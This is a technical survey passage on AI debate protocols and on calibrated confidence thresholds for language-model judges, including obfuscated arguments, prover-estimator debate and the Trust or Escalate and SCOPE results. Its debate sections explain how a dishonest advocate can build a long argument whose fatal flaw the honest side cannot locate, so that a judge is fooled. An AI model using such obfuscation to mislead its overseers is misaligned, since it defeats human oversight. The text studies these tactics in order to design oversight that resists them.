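The argument about copies needs none of these assumptions. It applies to any judge that makes some errors, doesn't learn from them and treats identical cases identically. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed confidence threshold fits that description quite well. Sampling its answers at random changes little, because the adversary can look for a case on which the judge is usually wrong. So once people can choose what to submit, the judge's error rate can exceed the rate measured on honest cases, even if that rate came with a statistical guarantee.

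## Theory: debate rules under which an unchecked argument loses

Unlike PQ learning and its sequential relatives, debate theory doesn't need cases with known answers. It assumes two advocates with opposite interests and a judge that can reliably check one small claim but not a long argument. Theorists look for rules that let the honest advocate lead the judge to a claim that exposes the error in the opponent's argument. These rules usually don't let the judge abstain, so an advocate whose argument is too hard to check loses.

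### Checking one disputed step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. One advocate, Alice, says how many primes there are below about a million, and the other, Bob, disputes her figure. The judge can test one number but not all of them in the time available, so Alice must also say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, so is her figure for at least one half, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. If Alice has told the truth, Bob has no wrong figure to point to.

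Suppose the judge's work can grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one advocate shows it a solution, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. With two advocates, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

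Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value of every logic gate in a computation and Bob gives the address of a gate she got wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which total about 23 bits for a computation with a million gates.

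Both results assume that the advocates have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and finding out could take him as long as counting the primes himself. For this reason, Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies. A real advocate may be sure that the opponent's conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

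*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the debate rules on physics problems. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debated problems would be too hard for them to solve alone. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They give examples but no win rates, so the experiments show that the strategy exists, but not how often it would fool a judge.

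They also give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The advocate picks a statement A that nobody can settle and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the false one is the implication, and otherwise it is A. The advocate then splits each of the two again with new unsettled statements. After seven rounds there are 128 small claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The honest advocate can prove that one of them is false but can only guess which.

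Checking a few steps at random doesn't help a judge much either. In a 100-step argument with one hidden flaw, ten random checks find the flaw 10% of the time. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one flaw, ten checks that find no flaw raise its confidence that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 53%. With an abstention loss of 0.20, it would have to check 75 of the 100 steps before accepting the argument. Random checks work much better when the conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If the conclusion would survive any nine errors, it can be false only if there are at least ten, and ten random checks find one of them at least 67% of the time.

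The best-known illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest advocate says that it has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a primality test and a proof that the test is correct. The dishonest advocate picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest advocate knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which unless it can factor the number. The dishonest advocate can make the same reply to the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but it is hard to tell which.

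The two situations look nearly the same to the judge. In both, one side says that a flaw in a complicated argument is unlikely, and the other says that there is probably one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step it checks in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would fool anyone for long, because the honest advocate could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. The physics arguments had no such giveaway. Honest arguments also had dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

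### Making advocates supply evidence

Barnes and Christiano had already added several rules to stop simpler tricks. One trick is to say something vague and decide later what it meant. Cross-examination counters this by letting the opponent question a copy of the advocate saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so a dishonest advocate must choose a meaning in advance or risk contradicting itself. Human debaters can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems that debate between computationally unbounded advocates can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

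Another trick is to keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check. The rule against this requires an advocate to give up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next. If neither advocate is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. Choosing is worthwhile only when the advocate expects to gain more from the next round than it gives up. This resembles the value-of-information rule for requesting evidence, except that the advocates make the decision, and they may know better than the judge where to look.

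Advocates also need a reason to state honest probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest advocate says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest advocate wins 98% of the time. Under a proper scoring rule, an advocate instead does best on average by stating its real belief. With a logarithmic rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The honest advocate's average penalty is then about 0.10 and the dishonest one's is about 0.18, because the dishonest advocate's penalty is much larger when the claim is false.

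None of these rules deals with obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination catches an advocate who contradicts itself, but an advocate can make a consistent argument with a flaw that even the advocate can't locate. Payments don't help when nobody knows which claim is worth paying for.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out every step that a careful person would need to verify her argument. Bob reads the argument and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find it with roughly as much work as it would take to solve the debated problem honestly, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

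Human judgement is often uncertain, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study, claiming there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version works efficiently only if small shifts in the raters' opinions can't add up to a large change in the conclusion. K measures how much these shifts can add up, and the number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, the "constant" number of human judgements that the published protocol samples on the disputed step is about 20 million. Fewer may be enough in practice, because proofs often use loose constants, but the judge still has to measure Alice's stated probability to within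 a fraction of a percentage point.

The argument can also be too long to write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on this work, considers an AI that solves a problem in relatively few steps that people can't judge. If there are 1,000 such steps and each takes 1,000 human-readable steps to justify, the full argument has a million. The debate could be cut to 2,000 steps if Alice wrote out the original 1,000 and only the one Bob picked were expanded, but Alice could then include claims whose truth neither advocate knows, which would hide the flaw again.

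### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the short debate but changes who must find the flaw. One advocate, the prover, splits claims into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if an answer drawn at random with that probability matches its own.
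2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, about right or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. A random draw from these probabilities then decides, for scoring purposes, which subclaims count as true and whether the claim follows from them.
4. The prover gains if the new probabilities disagree with the earlier one in the direction it named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
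5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, and neither side knows which one is false. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. It can then give every subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the main claim is certainly false. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover goes unrewarded because it can't show that the estimator is wrong, even though nobody finds the flaw.

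A true claim needs some protection against an estimator that doubts everything, and this is where stability comes in. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if

error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × largest error in any subclaim's probability.

If six of nine studies support a claim and the majority decides, ρ is 3. To make the claim look certainly false, the estimator must be wrong by at least a third on one of the six studies, and an honest prover can point to that error. If the claim needs all nine steps of an argument to be right, ρ is 9, because the estimator can make the claim look certainly false while being wrong by only a ninth on each step.

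The theorem has two halves. Completeness covers an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and whose arguments are stable. Soundness covers every prover, including one that uses unstable arguments or subclaims that nobody can settle. With d levels of splitting, they state that

honest prover's average reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does

any prover's average reward < (share of its answers that are correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η, against a suitable estimator.

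Here η is an error term that the estimator can shrink by computing more. With ρ = 3 and three levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/81, or about 0.0123. A prover that answers 10% of questions wrongly earns at most 0.0111 plus η, so η must be below about 0.0012 for honesty to be clearly better.

The bound on the estimator's computation quadruples each time η is halved and grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim. The estimator can therefore handle only a few pieces of evidence at a time, but claims are most stable when they rest on many. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice training has to find one. Soundness is also an average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right result in any particular debate.

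A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The original version required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank from the subclaims to the conclusion. It measured the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. The revision measures the error in each subclaim's overall probability, which allows for an estimator that gives some chance to all the subclaims failing together. An estimator that wrongly puts that chance at 5% is off by five points on every subclaim and on the conclusion, so ρ can't be below 1. Errors can therefore grow at each level, and the stakes have to grow with them by a factor of ρ. The honest prover's guaranteed reward now depends on ρ and d, whereas the original version guaranteed about 1/n for a question of length n.

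### True arguments that lose

An honest prover can lose with an argument that is less stable than the rules require. In a debate with a single split, where the stakes are three times higher for subclaims than for the original question, an estimator that denies a true conclusion takes a third of a point from the prover at the start. If the argument rests on six of nine studies, the prover wins that third back by pointing to the estimator's largest error. If the argument needs all nine steps, the largest error may be only a ninth, so the prover recovers a ninth of a point and loses overall. The estimator behaves just as it would against an obfuscated argument, and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

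The protocol therefore gains safety but loses coverage. Setting ρ to 9 would let the nine-step argument through, but with three levels it would also lower the reward for honesty from 1/81 to 1/6,561. The estimator would then have to be far more accurate for a false answer to earn noticeably less than a true one. Choosing ρ is therefore like choosing a confidence threshold, except that it sorts arguments by how fragile they are rather than how convincing they sound. Mathematical proofs are affected most, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending proofs to a proof checker such as Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

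The original version also suggests making arguments more stable by combining many pieces of evidence by vote. This is safe only if the pieces are sufficiently independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, an argument based on nine studies that share one faulty dataset would look stable.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns the stability requirement into an explicit rule. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and if it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, giving those that matter more a higher probability, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge can check a single claim.

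In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If Alice says that about two-thirds of them do and the claim is false, she has misstated at least a quarter of the papers she counts in favour, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a misstated one at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, one misstated paper would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rule, Alice loses with the second argument even if she describes all 50 papers correctly.

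With ρ = 4 and three levels, each run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 190 runs, each with one human check, catch it 95% of the time, whereas a tree with 99 branches at each of three levels has almost a million claims at the bottom. The guarantee holds for every question separately, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of checks must grow like ρ^d under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, which can be consulted but not inspected, so fragile arguments need many human checks under any such protocol.

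All this assumes the final check is always right. If people err on 1% of checks, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. The judge would then have to infer whether she is honest from how often she loses, perhaps 1% of runs if she is honest and 2.5% if she is not, and that takes many more runs.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a judge needs a second advocate. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Their protocols use a single advocate, as in consultancy, but let the judge spot-check the evidence. If a conclusion would still hold with errors in up to 5% of the answers behind it, a false conclusion requires more errors than that, and 59 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. The difficult part is stopping the advocate from adjusting its evidence once it sees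 what the judge wants to check. Some protocols do this by making the advocate send a short numerical summary of all its answers at the start. When the conclusion depends on every answer, the judge would have to check them all, so using a single advocate doesn't solve the problem of fragile arguments either.

So far, these results concern idealised players. Most experiments with language-model debaters have used simpler formats in which both sides have the same role.

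### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an interested party can show or withhold evidence but can't forge it. Milgrom and Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; journal version 1986) that a sufficiently sceptical decision maker can get all the relevant information from a single such party.

Suppose sellers have products with test scores from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely. If buyers treat a missing score as average, 5.5, sellers with a 6 or more will show theirs. A missing score then means 5 or less, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 will show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing their score. A sceptical buyer treats a missing score as a 1 from the start.

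For this to work, the buyer must know that the score exists and which way the seller would like to mislead, and showing the score must be free. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the decision maker lacks such knowledge or doesn't reason this way, competition between parties isn't generally enough to bring out the truth. Competition does help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to reveal what the other hides. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a second advocate can leave the decision maker worse off if disclosing evidence isn't free, because each party may disclose less when others might do so.

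In a dispute over a parcel, a seller's silence is informative only if honest sellers usually have proof of delivery. Suppose that half of the disputed parcels arrived, and that a seller can never produce a genuine receipt for one that didn't. If 80% of sellers whose parcels arrived have a receipt, a seller without one has about a 17% chance of being right. The judge can then be about 83% sure that the parcel didn't arrive, and with an abstention loss of 0.20 it should rule for the buyer. If only 40% have a receipt, the judge can be only about 63% sure, and it should abstain or ask for other evidence. The judge can use sceptical reasoning to decide which side to favour, but it also needs to know how often honest people lack proof to decide whether to rule.

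*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who must decide whether to accept a speaker's request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them. To make as few wrong decisions as possible, the listener fixes in advance which messages the speaker may send, which fact to check after each message, and when to accept.

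Suppose each of the two facts is a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one score at random and accepts if it is at least a half will be wrong 25% of the time. The error rate falls to about 17% if the listener instead lets the speaker choose which score to show and accepts only if it is at least two-thirds. The threshold has to be higher because the speaker will show the higher score. The lower error rate depends on the listener sticking to the rule and on the check being accurate.

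### Rejecting by default or abstaining

Each of these rules puts the burden of proof on one party (the prover, Alice or the seller), whose claim fails if the support for it is too weak. A judge that abstained would instead leave the question open.

Rejection is a sensible default in training, where the judge's verdict serves only as a reward. Giving little reward for unsupported claims encourages the model to make claims it can support, and nobody needs to conclude that the rejected claims are false. But when a verdict settles a real question, people may conclude that a claim is false because the argument for it failed, even though a fragile argument can fail when its conclusion is true.

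The choice can be put in terms of expected loss. Let wrongly accepting a claim cost 1, wrongly rejecting it a, and abstaining c, and let t be the share of unsupported claims that are nevertheless true. Rejecting them loses t × a on average, so it beats abstaining when t × a is less than c. Suppose t is 40% and c is 0.20. In a payment dispute, a wrong ruling takes the same sum from one side or the other, so a is about 1. Rejection then loses 0.40, and the judge should abstain. If an AI agent claims that a program is safe to run on a company's servers, wrongly refusing may cost only a delay. With a = 0.25, rejection loses 0.10 and is the better act. (Abstaining might well have the same effect in this second case, because the program doesn't run until someone approves it.)

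A heavier burden of proof makes a judge reject more true claims. If Glazer and Rubinstein's listener considers a wrong acceptance ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best cut-off in the two-score example rises from two-thirds to about 0.92. The listener then accepts only about 1% of unjustified requests but rejects 69% of justified ones. That trade-off may be right for a safety check, but it would be hard to defend in a dispute between two people with equal claims to the same money.

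The default also affects how people argue. A buyer who only wants the money frozen already has a reason to make the case unclear. That reason is stronger if the seller must prove delivery, because the buyer then wins an unclear case.

When neither side alone should bear the burden of proof, a judge could hold two debates, one for each answer, with a different advocate as the prover each time. If only one answer survives, the judge rules for it, and if neither does, the judge abstains. If both survive, at least one debate has gone wrong, perhaps because the judge made a mistake in a final check, and the judge should pass the case to another decision maker. This doubles the number of debates and still leaves the judge without a verdict whenever the only good argument for the true answer is fragile.

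## Benchmark experiments: thresholds that guarantee an error rate

Most experiments with real language-model judges look for a safe threshold on the judge's confidence, rather than limiting which arguments can win, as debate theory does. This approach assumes that future cases will resemble the calibration set, a sample of cases whose answers are known. Under that assumption, the judge's confidence doesn't have to be accurate. If a judge is right on only 80% of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence, the operator can see this in the calibration set and raise the threshold.

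### Setting the threshold

The operator first picks a ceiling α, the highest acceptable selective risk, and a failure probability δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that ceiling because the judge happened to do unusually well on the calibration set. With α = 5% and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the calibration sets the operator might have drawn should lead to a selective risk of 5% or less.

1. Run the judge on every case in the calibration set, and record its confidence and whether its verdict was right.
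2. List the thresholds to try, from the strictest to the loosest.
3. At the first threshold, count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Find the largest error rate r at which k or fewer errors in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the upper bound on the true error rate.
5. If the bound is at most α, move to the next threshold and repeat steps 3 and 4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

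If the first threshold fails, the judge abstains on everything. The bound in step 4 is exact even for small samples because the number of errors in n independent cases follows a binomial distribution.

The arithmetic is simplest when the judge makes no errors. The probability of n correct verdicts in a row is (1 − r)^n, and setting this equal to δ gives

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At δ = 0.05, certifying a selective risk of 5% takes 59 cases with no errors, and certifying 1% takes 299. Each error raises the number of cases required.

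| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed to certify 5% | Cases needed to certify 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers are manageable for common disputes but not for rare ones. Suppose disputes over forged receipts make up 2% of a judge's cases, and the judge is confident enough to rule on half of those. An ordinary sample would need about 29,900 labelled disputes to contain 299 verdicts on forged receipts, and all 299 would have to be right. A judge that errs on only 0.5% of them, half the ceiling, would have a 22% chance of making no errors.

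An operator with 20 forged-receipt cases, all judged correctly, can certify an error rate no lower than 14%. If a wrong verdict in such a case is 100 times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule allows a verdict only when the chance of error is below 1%. Twenty cases are far too few to establish that, so the judge should abstain on forged receipts or defer to a reviewer, however confident it is.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

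Each upper bound has a chance of up to δ of being too low. An operator who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes has up to 20 chances to accept one that is too loose. If all 20 were slightly too loose and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time at δ = 0.05. Real tests share most of their cases, so the figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

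The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 5% error rate requires 117 cases without an error instead of 59. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a correction of this kind for their image classifiers.

The stopping rule in step 5, known as fixed-sequence testing, lets the operator use the full δ at every step. The operator can end up with a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and that single test passes with a probability of at most δ.

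But the procedure can stop too soon. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 calibration cases fails even if every verdict is right, so the first threshold tested must accept at least 22. A cluster of errors among the most confident verdicts can also end the search before it reaches looser thresholds that would have passed.

### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi applied this procedure to language-model judges in *Trust or Escalate* (2024). Their judges pick the better of two answers, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the choice of most human annotators, or of the sole annotator if there is only one. The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the judge agrees with the annotators in at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases it decides.

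Simulated Annotators is a method for estimating the judge's confidence. The judge reads a few examples of one annotator's past choices, then gives a verdict on the new pair. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five annotators in all, and its confidence is the average probability it gives the winning answer. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On datasets with only one label per case, each set of examples contains different cases.

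They also arrange three judges in a cascade, from cheap to expensive. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judges each case first. If its confidence is below its threshold, it defers to GPT-3.5, which can defer to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the calibration cases that the earlier judges passed on, and each gets a third of δ. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays under α if all three do. With α and δ at 10%, however, splitting δ raises the minimum number of calibration cases each judge needs with no disagreements from 22 to 33, and the later judges have to meet that minimum on harder cases.

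Jung and colleagues ran the cascade on summaries (TL;DR), on conversations between users and chatbots (ChatArena), and on Auto-J, a small benchmark for testing judges that also allows ties. They used 500 calibration cases (392 for Auto-J), set δ to 10%, and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Verdicts given by GPT-4 |
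| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

In each case, close to the promised 90% of runs met the target. Without abstaining, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on about 78% of ChatArena cases and 63% of Auto-J cases. A simpler rule, accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence was at least 85%, covered 95% of ChatArena cases but met the 85% target in only 0.1% of runs. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), which trains a better confidence score for the same cascade, found that this rule never met the target on two other datasets.

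A more careful shortcut is to choose the loosest threshold at which observed disagreement in the calibration set is below 15%, without allowing for chance. With GPT-4 on ChatArena, this met the target in 54% of runs, with 61% coverage. The cascade met the target much more often without losing coverage, because its better confidence score made up for the stricter test.

The savings depend on how many times each judge reads a case. With a target of 80% on ChatArena and one simulated annotator, the cascade ruled on 78% of cases for about a fifth of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every case once. A version without GPT-4 ruled on 68% for about an eighth of that cost. At the 85% target, the cascade cost 0.66 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass with one simulated annotator and 2.85 times as much with five. The four extra annotators raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%. These figures exclude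 any human work needed to settle the remaining cases.

People disagreed more on the cases where the cascade abstained. The researchers collected three to five new annotations for each of 600 ChatArena cases. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the cascade had given a verdict, and 82% did when it had abstained. The similarity between paired answers in length or wording didn't differ significantly between these groups, so the judge probably wasn't relying on those cues.

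### A guarantee on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker promise that needs less data. The expected loss stays at or below α on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. One set may lead to a threshold that is too loose and another to one that is too strict. Their rule treats the next case as if it will have the worst possible loss, so the operator picks the loosest threshold at which

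(total loss on the n calibration cases + worst possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof requires that a stricter threshold never raises the loss on any case. This holds if the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 otherwise, since a stricter threshold can remove wrong verdicts but never add them. The operator can therefore limit wrong verdicts as a share of all cases. Selective risk, the share of given verdicts that are wrong, can rise with a stricter threshold because abstentions reduce the number of verdicts. If a judge has given ten verdicts with one error, and a stricter threshold removes five of the correct ones, its selective risk doubles from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

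In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), Angelopoulos calculates the extra allowance that selective risk needs, which depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is left out of the calibration set. If confidence ranks cases well, the threshold hardly moves. For an image classifier with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated allowance was 0.6 percentage points. Without the allowance, accuracy was just below 90%.

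In the worst case, the allowance is much larger. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that choosing among m thresholds with n calibration cases can push the expected loss above its target by an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, the paper's bound on the excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000.

### SCOPE and position bias

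A language model that compares two answers often favours one position, such as the first. This bias affects its token probabilities, so it can assign high confidence to a verdict that it would reverse if the answers were swapped. A confidence threshold doesn't catch such errors.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, have the judge read each pair in both orders. They average the two probabilities that answer A is better and measure uncertainty by the entropy of the average p:

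uncertainty = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

The uncertainty is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 at p = 0.5. Suppose the judge gives A a 95% chance when A comes first, but only 10% when B comes first. The average is 52.5%, so the uncertainty is almost at its maximum, although either judgment alone would have looked confident. If the judge instead gives A 95% and 90%, the average is 92.5% and the uncertainty is only about 0.27.

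Reading the two answers in both orders cancels only position bias. A judge that prefers long answers, or that is misled by a confident, fluent but false one, will choose the same answer both times, so this check does not detect either problem.

To set the threshold, Badshah and colleagues pick the loosest one at which

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted cases.

With a ceiling of 10% and 200 accepted cases, this rule allows 19 errors, while the exact binomial bound with δ = 10% allows only 14. With no errors, the rule needs 20 accepted cases for a ceiling of 5% and 100 for 1%, while the exact bound with δ = 5% needs 59 and 299. The rule also accepts a loose threshold even when a stricter one has failed.

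The paper states that this keeps the error rate at or below α on average for any judge, however poor, as long as new cases resemble the calibration set, but that can't be right in general. Suppose a judge guesses at random and attaches meaningless confidence scores to its guesses. With α = 10%, there is about a one in 1,000 chance that its ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, and the rule would then let it decide some new cases. It would seldom get to decide, but its average error rate when it did would be 50%. The proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, even though only the calibration cases helped to choose the threshold. The allowance in Angelopoulos's paper corrects this problem.

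The gap seems to matter little for judges whose confidence is informative. Badshah and colleagues tested three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-70B on 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks. They calibrated on a random half of the cases and averaged the results over 1,000 such splits. With a ceiling of 10%, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

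| Benchmark | Error rate without abstentions | Coverage with SCOPE, α = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 25–54% |
| RewardBench | 12–24% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 43–58% |

For a judge trained specially for comparisons, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. An average this close to the ceiling means that many individual runs must have exceeded it. An operator calibrates only once, so the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*, which limits how often a calibration set leads to a bad threshold, is more useful to them than a limit on the average error rate.

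Both baselines did worse. Accepting any verdict with a token probability of at least 90% gave error rates of 18–25% on MT-Bench. Setting the threshold so that the observed error rate in the calibration set was 10%, without adding the imaginary error, gave an error rate of 11.6% for the smallest Qwen model and accepted 10% of cases, whereas SCOPE accepted 25%. SCOPE accepted more cases because of its confidence score, since both baselines used token probabilities from a single reading. With the same score, adding the imaginary error can only reduce the number of accepted cases.

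On MT-Bench, SCOPE also covered more cases than a version of *Trust or Escalate* (25% vs. 23% with the smallest judge and 54% vs. 17% with the largest). But that version used a single judge instead of a cascade, and counted five simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities. Five votes can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so it had just three possible thresholds. It also had to meet the stricter guarantee.

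Coverage falls sharply when the ceiling is lower. For Llama-70B on MT-Bench, it dropped from 54% at a ceiling of 10% to 7% at 5%, and for the smallest Qwen model from 25% to 2%. Even the most confident verdicts must therefore include a fair number of disagreements with the annotators. Some of these may be the annotators' mistakes, but the threshold can't separate them from the judge's.

### Which confidence signals separate right from wrong

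All of these procedures work with any confidence score, even a useless one, but a poor score leads to few verdicts. AUROC, a common measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares the signals using Jung and colleagues' measurements for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and Badshah and colleagues' measurements for Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench.

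| Confidence signal | GPT-4, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the verdict token | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Simulated Annotators | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Agreement among five sampled verdicts | – | 0.46 |
| Agreement between the two orders | – | 0.68 |
| Entropy of the average over both orders | – | 0.78 |

Stated confidence was the least useful signal overall. In the main experiments of Badshah and colleagues, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 for every judge and benchmark. It was 0.50 for the specially trained judge, probably because that model had learned to output only a choice. The highest AUROC Jung and colleagues found for stated confidence was 0.61, with GPT-3.5 judging summaries.

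Token probabilities rank verdicts better than stated confidence does, but they are far too high. On AlpacaEval, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was about 22 percentage points with either measure. Simulated Annotators reduced the gap to under 10 points. A threshold set on cases with known answers corrects for confidence that is uniformly too high, but not for confidence that ranks verdicts poorly.

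Repeated sampling gave mixed results. Jung and colleagues found that simulating annotators improved the ranking of verdicts for every judge they tried. When they gave GPT-4 examples with random labels instead of real choices, its AUROC on AlpacaEval was still 0.71, so most of the gain there came from varying the prompt rather than imitating people. On summaries, random labels barely improved the ranking over token probabilities. Badshah and colleagues counted votes and found that Simulated Annotators ranked verdicts worse than a single token probability did on all three benchmarks.

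Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MT-Bench from 77% to 84%, but the size of the majority, used as a confidence score, did not help identify which verdicts were right. On RewardBench, the majority was right 91% of the time, so the judge could have kept its error rate within 10% without abstaining. With SCOPE, the same model abstained on 11% of those cases. Improving the verdicts can therefore increase coverage more than improving the confidence score.

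Confidence scores also become less reliable when there are more answers to choose from, because the judge must divide its probability among all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with people at pairs of confidence thresholds. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged summaries, the looser threshold gave better agreement than the stricter one in 14% of pairs with five candidates and 34% with 20. Having the judge first draw up a short list, then either choose from it or abstain, cut the figure for 20 candidates to 2% at the second stage. If the short list contains the annotators' choice 95% of the time and the judge picks correctly from it 95% of the time, overall agreement is at least about 90%, provided the short list is no less reliable on the cases where the judge is confident.

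### The limits of a calibrated threshold

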